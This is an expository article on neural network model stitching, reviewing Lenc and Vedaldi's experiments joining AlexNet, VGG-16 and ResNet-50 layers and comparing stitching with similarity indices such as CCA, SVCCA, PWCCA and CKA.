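In his thesis, which repeats and extends the 2015 stitching experiments, Lenc trained each stitching layer for seven epochs of 200,000 images at a constant learning rate of 0.01. That makes 1.4 million image presentations, slightly more than one pass through the ImageNet training set.

The weights of the stitching layer, E, started from random values. Before training, stitched networks made from AlexNet and three close relatives had a top-1 error of 99.7% or 99.8%, about the same as guessing. Any accuracy better than guessing therefore depended on what E learned, even though almost all of the computation happened in layers that had never been trained to work together.

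Lenc also tried starting from the identity map and from a random reordering of the channels, and varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These changes made little difference to the results. This is reassuring because the loss passes through several nonlinear layers of ψ', so, unlike in a simple least-squares problem, gradient descent can stop at a map E that is not the best one. In experiments on other networks, Csiszárik and colleagues found that training was most stable when E started from the linear map that best reproduced the receiver's own activations.

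Bansal and colleagues define the result of a stitch as the lowest loss that any map of the permitted kind could achieve, and treat the trained layer as an approximation. Finding a good map through training therefore shows that one exists, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that none does. A high error may mean that the sender's representation lacks information the receiver uses, that a linear map cannot extract that information, or that training did not find the right map.

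### What the test asks

Csiszárik and colleagues describe the question behind stitching as "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?" *KLAS* (2026), which stitches networks to improve the trade-off between accuracy and efficiency, still defines the goal in almost the same way.

This differs from the original definition of equivalence, φ'(x) ≈ E(φ(x)), which compares two sets of activations and does not mention a task. The connection runs through the late layers. If E reproduced the receiver's features exactly, then

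ψ'(E(φ(x))) = ψ'(φ'(x)) for every image x,

and the stitched network would make the same predictions as the receiver, including the same mistakes. An exact match therefore guarantees a successful stitch. It follows that if even the best linear E leaves the stitched network clearly worse than the receiver, no linear map can reproduce the receiver's features exactly.

The converse is false, and the map (a, b) → (0, a − b) is a counterexample. For a linear E and a fully connected network, Bansal and colleagues describe a successful stitch as a match only in the part of the feature space that matters for a low loss. But the experimenter doesn't have to decide how close two sets of activations must be to count as equal. The result is an error rate, and the intact receiver's error is a natural reference point.

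The result also depends on the stitch's direction. A good result with network A as sender and network B as receiver is evidence that A's features cover B's, at least for B's task. Testing for equivalence also requires a stitch from B to A. In the toy example both directions work, because (u, v) → (v, u/2) turns the receiver's features back into the sender's. If the receiver instead stored only the difference a − b, a linear map could still compute that feature from (a, b), but no map could recover a and b from the difference. A sender that stored only the difference could still pass the stitching test in the other direction by supplying (a − b, 0) to a receiver that subtracts its second input from its first.

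Lenc and Vedaldi note that the sender's representation φ could come from a network trained on a different task from the receiver's, or from a handcrafted method such as HOG. The labels and late layers always belong to the receiver's task, so the test can measure how useful one network's features are for another network's task.

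## What did the first stitching experiment find in 2015?

Every stitched network that Lenc and Vedaldi reported in 2015 joined the earlier layers of one of three other networks to the later layers of AlexNet. They cut all four networks after each of the five convolutional layers and always joined them at matching depths, so the output of another network's Conv3 went into the part of AlexNet that normally follows its own Conv3. This gave fifteen stitched networks.

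The senders had nearly the same structure as AlexNet but different training histories. IMNET, the reference network that came with the software library Caffe, had learned from the same ImageNet photographs as AlexNet. PLCS had learned to recognise types of scene from Places, a database of over seven million labelled pictures. PLCS-H had learned from a mixture of Places and ImageNet.

IMNET is nearly identical to AlexNet. In the later journal version of the paper, Lenc and Vedaldi report a top-1 error of 42.6% for both networks, and the only structural difference they mention is the order of pooling and normalisation between layers.

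### The fifteen error rates

The table gives the top-1 error of each stitched network. The intact AlexNet has an error of 43%.

| Joined after | IMNET as sender | PLCS-H as sender | PLCS as sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

With the identity map in place of a trained stitching layer, the error was above 99%.

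The stitching penalty, as later authors call it, is the stitched network's error minus the intact receiver's error. After Conv1 it rounds to zero percentage points for all three senders. For IMNET it stays at 3 points from Conv2 to Conv4 and rises to 7 at Conv5. For PLCS it grows at every step and reaches 22 points, or about 11,000 more mistakes on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. That stitched network's top-5 error is 39%, almost double AlexNet's 20%.

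Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that Conv1 and Conv2 are interchangeable between all the networks, which fits the idea that early layers compute a description of the image that suits many tasks. Conv5 is not fully interchangeable, especially when the sender is PLCS, so they regarded it as specific to the task. They considered all these features compatible to some extent, because even the worst stitched network is far better than guessing.

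### How much of the penalty comes from the task?

The IMNET column complicates the second conclusion. IMNET and AlexNet learned the same task from the same photographs, so a difference in task cannot explain the 7-point penalty at Conv5. Either two separate training runs produce Conv5 features that no linear map can fully reconcile, or a good map exists and training did not find it.

Lenc provided the missing comparison in his thesis by stitching the Caffe network to itself. A perfect stitching layer exists in that case, so any remaining penalty measures how far training falls short of finding it. He also repeated the 2015 experiment three times with different random seeds and added two of AlexNet's fully connected layers, FC6 and FC7. The table gives his average top-1 errors, compared with 42.5% for each intact receiver.

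| Joined after | Caffe network to itself | Caffe network (IMNET) to AlexNet | PLCS-H to AlexNet | PLCS to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43.0% | 43.5% | 43.4% | 43.5% |
| Conv2 | 45.9% | 47.4% | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| Conv3 | 44.6% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 49.1% |
| Conv4 | 44.9% | 46.1% | 48.7% | 53.5% |
| Conv5 | 45.4% | 47.5% | 50.6% | 61.4% |
| FC6 | – | 49.5% | 54.8% | 67.4% |
| FC7 | – | 47.3% | 56.2% | 75.4% |

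Up to Conv4, the repeated results are within 1.5 points of the originals. At Conv5 they are 1.4 to 3.6 points lower, which suggests that some of the original stitching layers at that depth were not the best available. The results varied little between runs. For the stitches to AlexNet, the standard deviation was below 0.3 points in 18 of 21 cases and never above 0.9.

Stitching the Caffe network to itself lowers performance by 0.5 to 3.4 points, although a perfect solution exists. Stitching it to AlexNet lowers performance by only 0.5 to 2.1 points more. So at least half of the loss between these two networks probably comes from imperfect training of the stitching layer rather than from their features. The comparison is slightly rough because the receiver is the Caffe network in one column and AlexNet in the other. Even so, it supports equivalence between networks trained on the same data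 more strongly than the 2015 figures did.

Subtracting the Caffe network's error from that of PLCS at the same depth measures the effect of the task better than the raw error does. The difference is zero at Conv1 and slightly negative at Conv2, then grows to 3.8 points at Conv3, 7.4 at Conv4, 13.9 at Conv5 and 28.1 at FC7. Depth alone does little harm, since the Caffe network's FC7 features still give an error of 47.3%, but depth combined with different training does a great deal. The growing difference is stronger evidence than the raw error at Conv5 for Lenc and Vedaldi's view that the late layers are specialised.

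The word "task" needs some care, however, because PLCS differs from AlexNet in both its training photographs and the categories it was trained to distinguish. Either could have shaped its late layers. PLCS-H can't separate the two explanations, because it was trained on ImageNet's photographs together with their labels. Separating them would require training a sender on ImageNet's photographs with a different set of categories.

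The transfer experiments of Yosinski and colleagues support the general pattern with a different method. Their same-task control also let them separate two causes of the loss. Broken co-adaptation between neighbouring layers caused most of it in layers three to five, and specialised features caused most of it in layers six and seven. In Lenc's figures, specialisation already accounts for the larger part of the PLCS penalty at Conv4. The two results need not conflict, because Yosinski and colleagues used two random halves of ImageNet, which resemble each other much more than ImageNet resembles a collection of scenes.

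### Why the first layer matches so well

The perfect result at Conv1 is fairly simple to explain, because every activation in this layer is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant before the ReLU. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each with 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. If the stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, it can reproduce AlexNet's features exactly whenever each of AlexNet's filters is a weighted sum of the sender's 96 filters.

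This is not guaranteed, because combining 96 filters can produce only a small part of the possible 363-weight filters. But Yosinski and colleagues point out that networks trained on photographs almost always learn the same kinds of first-layer filters, whatever their task. Some are Gabor filters, striped patches that respond to edges of a particular direction and width, and others respond to blobs of colour. Two networks with such filters can probably reproduce each other's filters quite accurately, even if one learned from objects and the other from scenes.

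### What the design leaves open

None of the fifteen stitched networks had an untrained sender. Lenc and Vedaldi reported only one control for this experiment, the identity map, which shows that the stitching layer is necessary but not whether the sender's training is. Without an untrained sender for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of a good result comes from what the sender has learned and how much from the stitching layer and the receiver.

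This matters most in the early layers. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so 96 random weighted sums could preserve much of the useful information in a small patch. A stitching layer might then approximate AlexNet's features fairly well from the outputs of an untrained network.

In a related test, Yosinski and colleagues had given the first layers of a network random weights, frozen them and trained the rest. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and dropped almost to chance with three or more. This suggests that an untrained sender would have done badly, at least after the first layers. The evidence is indirect because they trained the upper layers from scratch. They also noted that training with three random layers had failed to converge and might work better with other settings. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested untrained senders directly, using other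 networks, and found a high penalty, especially in late layers.

The lack of this control most weakens the third conclusion, that all the features are compatible to some extent. That conclusion rests on a comparison with guessing, which is very easy to beat when the stitching layer can learn from more than a million labelled photographs. PLCS's 65% error at Conv5 shows that its features contain information about ImageNet's categories, but features that had little in common with AlexNet's could contain such information too.

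All the stitches also run in one direction, so the 2015 table tests only covering, not full equivalence. Nobody tested whether AlexNet's early layers could supply the late layers of PLCS. This might work quite well even at Conv5, where the opposite direction works badly, because a network trained on a thousand kinds of object may learn a lot that is useful for recognising scenes.

Every result also depends on how much error AlexNet's late layers can tolerate, because AlexNet was the only receiver. If these layers are unusually tolerant of small errors in their input, all the penalties understate how much the features differ.

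Lenc and Vedaldi did not say how small the penalty must be for two representations to count as equivalent. They describe the match with IMNET as very good up to Conv4, where the penalty is 3 points, and the match with PLCS-H as slightly less good, with a penalty of 6 points at that depth. A limit of 5 points would give nearly the same verdicts, with IMNET passing up to Conv4, PLCS-H up to Conv3 and PLCS up to Conv2. With a limit of 2 points, only Conv1 would pass. The choice of limit is a matter of judgement, and the error rates are more informative than the label "equivalent".

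The summary of the 2015 paper describes the early layers as interchangeable between different architectures. This goes further than the experiment, in which all four networks had five convolutional layers and almost the same design. The experiment shows that features can agree across training runs and, in the early layers, across training data. It was still unknown whether they agree across substantially different designs. Bansal and colleagues summarise the finding more cautiously, saying that certain early layers of a network trained on Places are compatible with AlexNet.

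### One title, several dates

Lenc and Vedaldi posted the paper online in November 2014 and presented it at CVPR in June 2015. They submitted a much longer version to the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in September 2017. The journal accepted it in April 2018, published it online that May and included it in a 2019 issue. Lenc's 2018 thesis lists the longer version as still under review.

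Both versions have the same title, so a citation to "Lenc and Vedaldi" may give any of several years. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* lists the 2015 and 2019 versions as separate references, while Bansal and colleagues credit stitching to the 2015 paper. The idea dates from 2015, since the conference paper already contains the stitching layer, the name "Franken-CNN" and the table of fifteen results. IMNET became CNet in the later version, and AlexNet, abbreviated as ALEXN in the first, became ANet.

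In the 2019 journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi added experiments that joined layers at different depths and networks of different designs. Their earlier experiments had joined only matching layers of near-identical networks.

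## What happened when different layers and architectures were joined?

Lenc and Vedaldi made their definition of equivalence more precise before presenting the new stitched networks. The error rates below come from Lenc's thesis, which describes the same experiments.

### Covering, a one-way relation

In their 2015 paper, Lenc and Vedaldi called two representations equivalent if a map E turned one into the other, without requiring a map back. In the journal version, they call this one-way relation covering, written φ → φ', and two representations are equivalent only if each covers the other.

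Covering orders representations roughly as "at least as tall as" orders people. Every representation covers itself, because the identity map takes it to itself (the relation is reflexive). If E takes φ to φ' and E' takes φ' to φ'', then applying E and then E' takes φ to φ'', so φ covers φ'' (the relation is transitive). This remains true if the maps have to be linear, because the composition of two linear maps is linear.

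Two different representations can cover each other, as (a, b) and (2b, a) do, just as two different people can be equally tall. The order ≤ on numbers doesn't allow this, since x ≤ y and y ≤ x make x and y the same number. Mathematicians call a relation like covering a preorder. It can also leave two representations unranked, because if one stores only a and the other only b, neither covers the other.

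### Stitching a network to itself at every depth

The first new experiment used a single network, the Caffe version of AlexNet. Lenc and Vedaldi passed the output of one layer through a stitching layer and used the result to replace the output of any other layer. They did this with the outputs of the five convolutional layers, taken before the ReLU, and of the three pooling layers, taken after the ReLU. A pooling layer shrinks each feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

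The table gives the top-1 error of each stitched network, averaged over three training runs. Each row is the layer that supplies the features, and each column is the layer whose output they replace. The intact network has an error of 42.5%.

| | Conv1 | Pool1 | Conv2 | Pool2 | Conv3 | Conv4 | Conv5 | Pool5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
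| Pool1 | 52.8 | 43.8 | 58.8 | 63.3 | 81.8 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 99.1 |
| Conv2 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 70.5 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 95.7 |
| Pool2 | 52.8 | 48.6 | 46.1 | 43.9 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 60.8 | 74.4 |
| Conv3 | 51.6 | 48.1 | 45.9 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 76.3 |
| Conv4 | 50.5 | 47.7 | 45.6 | 44.2 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 63.8 |
| Conv5 | 58.2 | 50.9 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 45.4 | 59.2 |
| Pool5 | 67.3 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 49.1 | 48.6 | 47.4 | 45.0 | 43.3 |

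The errors on the diagonal, from 43.0% to 45.9%, show the loss from training the stitching layer alone.

To the right of the diagonal, the stitched network skips layers, and accuracy often collapses. Replacing only Conv3, by sending Pool2 to Conv3's place, is fairly harmless, with 47.5% error. Conv3 before its ReLU is a set of 3×3 linear filters applied to Pool2, so one linear layer only has to imitate another. If the stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, its only limitation is that it can't see neighbouring positions. Replacing Conv2, which has wider 5×5 filters, in the same way gives a higher error of 58.8%. Pool1 and Conv2 have the same 27 × 27 grid, so this result cannot come from shrinking the feature maps, which Lenc and Vedaldi suggest causes some of the damage from skipping Conv2.

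To the left of the diagonal, the photograph goes through some layers twice. For example, when Conv4's output replaces Pool2's, the network then runs Conv3, Conv4 and Conv5 as usual. The error is 44.2%, almost the same as when Pool2's output replaces itself. Conv4's output even works slightly better in Conv3's place than Conv3's own output does. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* also reports this odd result for other networks.

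Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that deep layers cover earlier ones, but not the reverse. They take this to mean that the stitching layer, although only linear, can learn to "undo" the effect of several layers. But when they used it to rebuild the pixels of the input image, the error stayed above 94%.

The word "undo" is probably too strong. Conv4 has a 13 × 13 grid, while Conv1 has 96 channels on a 55 × 55 grid. A 1×1 stitching layer from Conv4 can supply only 13 × 13 × 96 = 16,224 independent numbers in place of Conv1's 290,400, and interpolation fills in the rest. The error is still only 50.5%, so the later layers can evidently work with much coarser features than they normally receive. The same limit makes the failure with pixels less surprising, because a pixel has three channels and a 1×1 layer from Conv4 could pass on only 13 × 13 × 3 = 507 numbers for the whole image.

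In 2023, *Model Stitching* found the same asymmetry in small residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. It tested all 256 ordered pairs of 16 designs. Accuracy was high whenever the relative depth of the sender's layer was the same as or greater than that of the receiver's layer. The paper questions whether such stitches recover the receiver's features at all.

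The matrix entry for Conv5 in Conv4's place, 53.9%, is less trustworthy because it has a standard deviation of 14.3 points over the three runs. Two runs at about 46% and one at about 70% would produce these figures, so one unlucky run may account for the whole anomaly. Measured covering also need not be transitive. If a stitching penalty of up to 10 points counts as success, Pool2 covers Conv3 (5.0 points) and Conv3 covers Conv4 (8.7 points), but Pool2 does not cover Conv4 (12.8 points), because the penalties add up.

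### AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Lenc and Vedaldi then joined AlexNet to two stronger networks trained on the same ImageNet task. VGG-16 has a top-1 error of 28.5% and thirteen convolutional layers, all with 3×3 filters, arranged in five blocks that each end in a pooling layer. ResNet-50 is deeper, with a top-1 error of 24.6%, and has residual connections, which add the input of a group of layers to that group's output. The networks have no obvious matching layers, so Lenc and Vedaldi tried every combination of the chosen cutting points.

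The table shows the top-1 error when outputs from VGG-16's later layers replaced outputs in AlexNet. Each column gives a VGG-16 output and its grid size, and each row gives the AlexNet output it replaced. "Block 4" and "Block 5" are the outputs of the last convolutional layer in each block, before the ReLU and pooling.

| AlexNet output replaced | Block 4 (28 × 28) | Pool4 (14 × 14) | Block 5 (14 × 14) | Pool5 (7 × 7) |
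|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 49.5% | 46.6% | 71.7% | 54.9% |
| Pool1 | 53.0% | 45.9% | 49.2% | 46.4% |
| Conv2 | 47.5% | 42.6% | 47.0% | 39.9% |
| Pool2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 49.2% | 38.8% |
| Conv3 | 96.4% | 43.6% | 50.0% | 36.8% |
| Conv4 | 99.4% | 48.7% | 68.2% | 35.8% |
| Conv5 | 99.9% | 54.7% | 67.0% | 35.1% |
| Pool5 | 99.9% | 72.4% | 99.9% | 34.9% |

The best stitched network replaces AlexNet's Pool5 features with VGG-16's and has an error of 34.9%, which is 7.6 points lower than AlexNet's. Lenc and Vedaldi say this suggests that much of VGG-16's power lies in its convolutional layers. Replacing AlexNet's Conv2 features with VGG-16's Pool5 features also gives a lower error than AlexNet's, even though the signal then passes through three more of AlexNet's convolutional layers.

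This result is good evidence that AlexNet's late layers can use VGG-16's features, but it rules out an exact match, which would have given AlexNet's own error of 42.5%.

In the opposite direction, AlexNet's features can only partly replace VGG-16's. The lowest error, with AlexNet's Conv1 in place of VGG-16's first block, is 41.7%, 13 points higher than the intact VGG-16's. Mapping AlexNet's Pool5 to VGG-16's Pool5 gives an error of 56.0%. Deep AlexNet features also fail in VGG-16's early layers, though not in AlexNet's own. Using Conv5 in place of VGG-16's first pooling layer gives an error of 99.3%. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that the map may be too constrained to convert these features.

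ResNet-50's features could replace VGG-16's well only near the top of the networks. Features from ResNet-50's last block gave an error of 31.4% in place of VGG-16's Block 5, and 34.3% in place of Pool5. Features from its early layers did much worse, giving errors of about 50% or more wherever they were inserted. VGG-16's features could not replace ResNet-50's at all, as the error never fell below 90%. Lenc and Vedaldi hypothesized that VGG-16's features are incompatible because it has no residual connections, but they did not test this.

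### Does resolution matter more than depth?

Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the size of a layer's grid predicts compatibility better than its depth. For example, VGG-16's Block 4 ends with the network's tenth convolutional layer, but its 28 × 28 grid is closest in size to the 27 × 27 grid of AlexNet's second, Conv2. When Block 4 replaces Conv2, the error is 47.5%. Replacing AlexNet's Conv2 with the one from the Caffe network, which has a nearly identical design, gives 47.4%.

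This makes sense if grid size is a rough measure of progress through a network. Most image networks shrink the grid in steps as they combine small details into larger patterns, whether they use one layer or three between steps. Counting layers instead would put VGG-16's tenth layer far beyond every layer in AlexNet.

The individual results follow the rule only loosely. ResNet-50's last block has a 7 × 7 grid, the same as VGG-16's Pool5, but it works better when joined to VGG-16's Block 5, which has a 14 × 14 grid. For six of AlexNet's eight cutting points, the best place to enter VGG-16 had a grid about twice as fine as AlexNet's at the cut. Joining ResNet-50's first layer to VGG-16's second block gave an error of 99.7%, even though both have 112 × 112 grids.

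The larger problem is that when resolutions differ, the feature maps must be resized, which can itself reduce accuracy, especially when they have to shrink. All 35 stitches from VGG-16 outputs of 28 × 28 or finer into AlexNet layers of 13 × 13 or coarser had errors above 92%. When VGG-16's Block 4 took the place of AlexNet's Conv3, the error was 96.4%. It was only 43.6% with Pool4, where VGG-16's own ReLU and pooling have already shrunk the same features to 14 × 14. The content of the features is unlikely to explain the failure, since Pool4 contains only information that was already in Block 4.

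Lenc and Vedaldi acknowledge that resizing may shift the scores, but argue that stitches with the same change of size still differ clearly. The matrix for the Caffe network supports this, since stitches that reduce the grid by a factor of about 2.1 have errors from 53.7% to 96.7%, depending on the layers.

Four layers of that network, from Pool2 to Conv5, also share a 13 × 13 grid and need no resizing. Among them, sending features forward gives errors of 47.5% to 60.8%, and sending them back gives 44.2% to 45.7%, apart from the one unstable result. So the asymmetry between deep and early layers is real, but the effect of resolution alone remains uncertain. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025), which uses stitching to combine separately trained networks, avoids the issue by joining only layers that work at the same image scale.

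### Missing information, or a map that is too simple?

Whether one layer can cover another depends on whether a linear map can extract the necessary information, as well as on whether the information is present. A network computes each layer from the one before it, so an early layer always contains whatever is needed to compute a later one. If only information mattered, the layers of a single network would rank in the opposite order from the experiment. Conv1 determines Pool1 completely, yet putting it in Pool1's place gives an error of 93.8%, because computing Pool1 from Conv1 takes a ReLU, a normalisation step and pooling, which a linear map cannot perform.

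A similar argument applies to stitching between networks trained on the same categories. If E could be any function, it could compute the sender's predicted category and output the receiver's features for a stored photograph of that category. If the receiver classifies the stored photographs correctly, the stitched network would be as accurate as the sender. Any error beyond the sender's own must therefore come from the restriction on E, from resizing or from poor training.

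When AlexNet's Pool5 features are fed into VGG-16's later layers, the error is 56.0%, compared with 28.5% for VGG-16 alone. AlexNet's own later layers reach 42.5% from the same features, so missing information cannot explain the 13.5-point rise from 42.5% to 56.0%. It may explain some or all of the 14-point difference between 28.5% and 42.5%.

Poor training may well explain the worst results. Replacing AlexNet's Pool5 with VGG-16's Block 5 gives 99.9% error, the same as guessing, while using VGG-16's Pool5 gives 34.9%. Even without pooling, a linear map should be able to extract some useful information from Block 5. Lenc used the same learning rate and number of training steps for every stitch, so other settings might have improved some of them.

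The failure of VGG-16 in ResNet-50 looks suspicious for the same reason. After ResNet-50's last block, only average pooling and one fully connected layer remain, so a stitching layer there does nearly the same job as a new linear classifier trained on VGG-16's features. It would be strange if such a classifier were wrong more than 90% of the time. If Lenc and Vedaldi tried stitching at this point, the failure is more likely due to training than to the missing residual connections.

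Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, found examples of all three causes in large vision transformers. One attempt at stitching failed because of how the stitching layer was trained. They sent features from the second layer of DINOv2, which learned from images alone, into SigLIP2, which learned from images and text, and tested the result on satellite photographs. Accuracy was 25.1% when they trained the stitching layer only on the classification loss. It rose to 51.7% when they first trained the layer to reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then trained it on the classification loss.

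That stitching layer was a small nonlinear network. A linear one reached only 26.1% at the same depth, so the layer's complexity can also affect the result. From the sixth layer on, though, the linear layer was never more than 3 points behind the nonlinear one. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that the design and position of the stitching layer affect how similar two models appear.

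Some failures probably reflect missing information. CLIP, another network trained on images and text, was the weakest of the four that Mai and colleagues compared. Even with the improved training, a stronger receiver could not reach its usual performance using CLIP's features, but CLIP did well as a receiver of features from stronger networks. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender may discard details that the receiver cannot recover. Similarly, features from VGG-16, the stronger network, could replace AlexNet's much better than AlexNet's could replace VGG-16's.

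## How else were representations compared between 2015 and 2021?

Lenc and Vedaldi judged how well one representation could be mapped to another by running the rest of the second network on the result. Most comparisons over the next six years used only the activations of two layers for the same images. Some researchers searched these activations for matching units, while others reduced the relation between the layers to a single number, called a similarity index.

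### Pairing channels by correlation

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network derived from AlexNet on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. The copies reached top-1 accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then ran the networks on the validation images and correlated each channel of one network with every channel at the same depth of another. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of a channel's activations, and searching for each channel's best match can pair similar channels even when the networks have them in different orders.

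In Conv1, 17% of the channels had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in Conv2, 63% in Conv3 and 92% in Conv4, then fell to 75% in Conv5. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features, but each also learns some that the others lack. Requiring every channel to have its own partner made some pairs much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that one network may use six channels for human faces where another uses five, leaving one channel over.

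To allow for such cases, they trained mapping layers, which they compared to Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching layer. Each was a 1×1 convolution that predicted a second network's channels from the first's, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. Training matched activations directly, by minimising the squared error of the predictions, without using the second network's later layers.

In the first two layers, a few input channels were enough to predict each channel. In Conv1, an average of 4.7 inputs gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 with no penalty. In Conv2, an average of 2.5 inputs did nearly as well as all 256. Li and colleagues infer that these layers store some features in single channels and spread others over small groups.

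From Conv3 on, the maps fitted badly even with no penalty. Their error was 0.43 to 0.48, close to the error under the strongest penalty, which presumably removed nearly all the weights. Poor training may explain part of this, because a slight penalty lowered the error in all five layers even though an unpenalised map can represent everything a penalised one can. Overfitting is unlikely to explain this improvement, because so many images and positions were available for training.

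Lenc got a very different result from stitching two networks of this kind. At Conv5, using the Caffe network's features raised AlexNet's error by only 5 points. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues used activations after the ReLU and Lenc used those before it. But the two methods also measure different things, since Li and colleagues scaled all channels to count equally and matching by task loss does not weight them equally.

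### Wang's subspace matches

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for groups of units, of any size, that match between two networks. Two groups match if each unit in either group is approximately a weighted sum of the units in the other. Their algorithm starts with all the units in both layers and removes any that cannot be approximated, within a chosen tolerance, by a weighted sum of the other layer's remaining units. It repeats this until no more units need to be removed. The score is the share of units that remain.

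Wang and colleagues applied this to VGG and ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using five differently initialised networks in each experiment. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the score was almost zero. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, which they attribute to the shared input images and to the similar answers that accurate networks must give. Even in these layers, they found very few small matching groups.

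The score is so strict that two networks can share information and still score zero. Let a, b and c be uncorrelated quantities with mean zero and equal variance, and suppose one network stores (a, b) and the other stores (a + c, b + c). In both networks, subtracting the second unit from the first gives a − b. But no unit in either network can be reproduced exactly from the other network's units, so the algorithm deletes all four. The score is zero for any tolerance below 0.71, where a tolerance of 1 would accept anything. Wang and colleagues ask whether their result means that the networks learn completely different representations or that subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity.

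### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares directions instead of units, so it does find a − b. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other layer. After subtracting each column's mean, the method works as follows:

1. Find the weights w and s for which the combinations Xw and Ys have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁.
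2. Find the next best pair, with each new combination uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer. This gives ρ₂, and so on.
3. Stop when the narrower layer has no directions left, and average the correlations.

In the example, the first pair is a − b in both networks, with a correlation of 1. The second pair is a + b in one network and a + b + 2c in the other, with a correlation of 0.58, so the average is 0.79.

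CCA considers every weighted combination of a layer's activations, so multiplying either layer's activations by any invertible matrix doesn't change the score. Such a multiplication doesn't affect linear equivalence either, so CCA seems like a natural way to test for it without training a stitching layer.

This freedom is a problem for wide layers. If a layer has as many independent units as there are images, some weighted combination of them reproduces any pattern of values across those images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that every index with this invariance gives all such layers the same score, whatever they compute. Real networks can have layers this wide. AlexNet's Conv1, for example, outputs almost six times as many numbers per image as ImageNet has validation images. Treating each grid position as a further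 example avoids the problem, but only when both layers have matching positions.

### SVCCA and PWCCA

Plain CCA also gives every direction equal weight, however little it contributes to the layer. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a layer of 50 directions, all of which reappear perfectly in two larger layers of 200 directions each. The other 150 directions are noise in one larger layer and useful in the other, but CCA gives the same correlations for both comparisons.

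SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first uses a singular value decomposition to sort a layer's directions by variance. It keeps the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance, drops the rest as probable noise, and applies CCA to what is left. An invertible linear map leaves the score unchanged only if the same directions are kept. Scaling up a low-variance direction a thousandfold could change which directions are kept.

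Raghu and colleagues did check some of these directions by running a network. They reduced a fully connected layer of 512 units to its top 25 SVCCA directions, and without retraining, the network was almost as accurate as before. However, this tested how a network uses its own features, and the result is not part of the similarity score. When they compared two training runs, the first and last layers were more similar across runs than the middle ones, in line with the results of Li and colleagues.

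Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut-off with a weighted average. They had noticed that many canonical correlations went on changing long after a network's accuracy had settled, which suggested that those directions did not matter much. In projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), the score is

Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|,

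where hᵢ is the i-th canonical combination from the first layer and zⱼ is the j-th unit of that layer, both as lists of values over the images. A direction that accounts for more of the layer's activity gets more weight. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score. They also depend on the individual units, so even a rotation of that layer can change it. Kornblith and colleagues list uniform scaling as the only general invariance of PWCCA.

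With this index, Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10's true labels with networks that had memorised random labels. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on true labels. Wider networks also ended up more similar to each other than narrow ones did.

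### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity index should not be invariant to every invertible linear map. Gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and the directions with the largest variance tend to be similar across training runs. An index that is invariant to scale gives agreement in these directions the same weight as agreement in the directions with the least variance.

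Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares relations between images. For each layer, it takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of images, which gives an n × n table for n images. It then multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the results and normalises the sum. The linear version needs only the centred activations:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

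where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum over the two tables. It is also the sum of the squared dot products between each unit of one layer and each unit of the other.

Rotations and reflections preserve dot products between images, so they leave CKA unchanged. Reordering the channels is a special case. Multiplying a whole layer by one number also leaves CKA unchanged, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally, but stretching a single channel changes the score. The two networks in the stitching example store (a, b) and (2b, a). If a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA is 0.86, and it falls to 0.71 if the second network stores 10b instead of 2b. CCA is 1 in both cases, and a linear stitch would work perfectly.

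In a ReLU network, stretching a single channel can be one of the rescalings that provably leave the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues argue from what training tends to produce, so their argument does not make CKA a test of whether two representations are interchangeable. They also could not simply make CKA ignore these stretches, because an index that ignores both rotations and the stretching of single channels ignores every invertible linear map.

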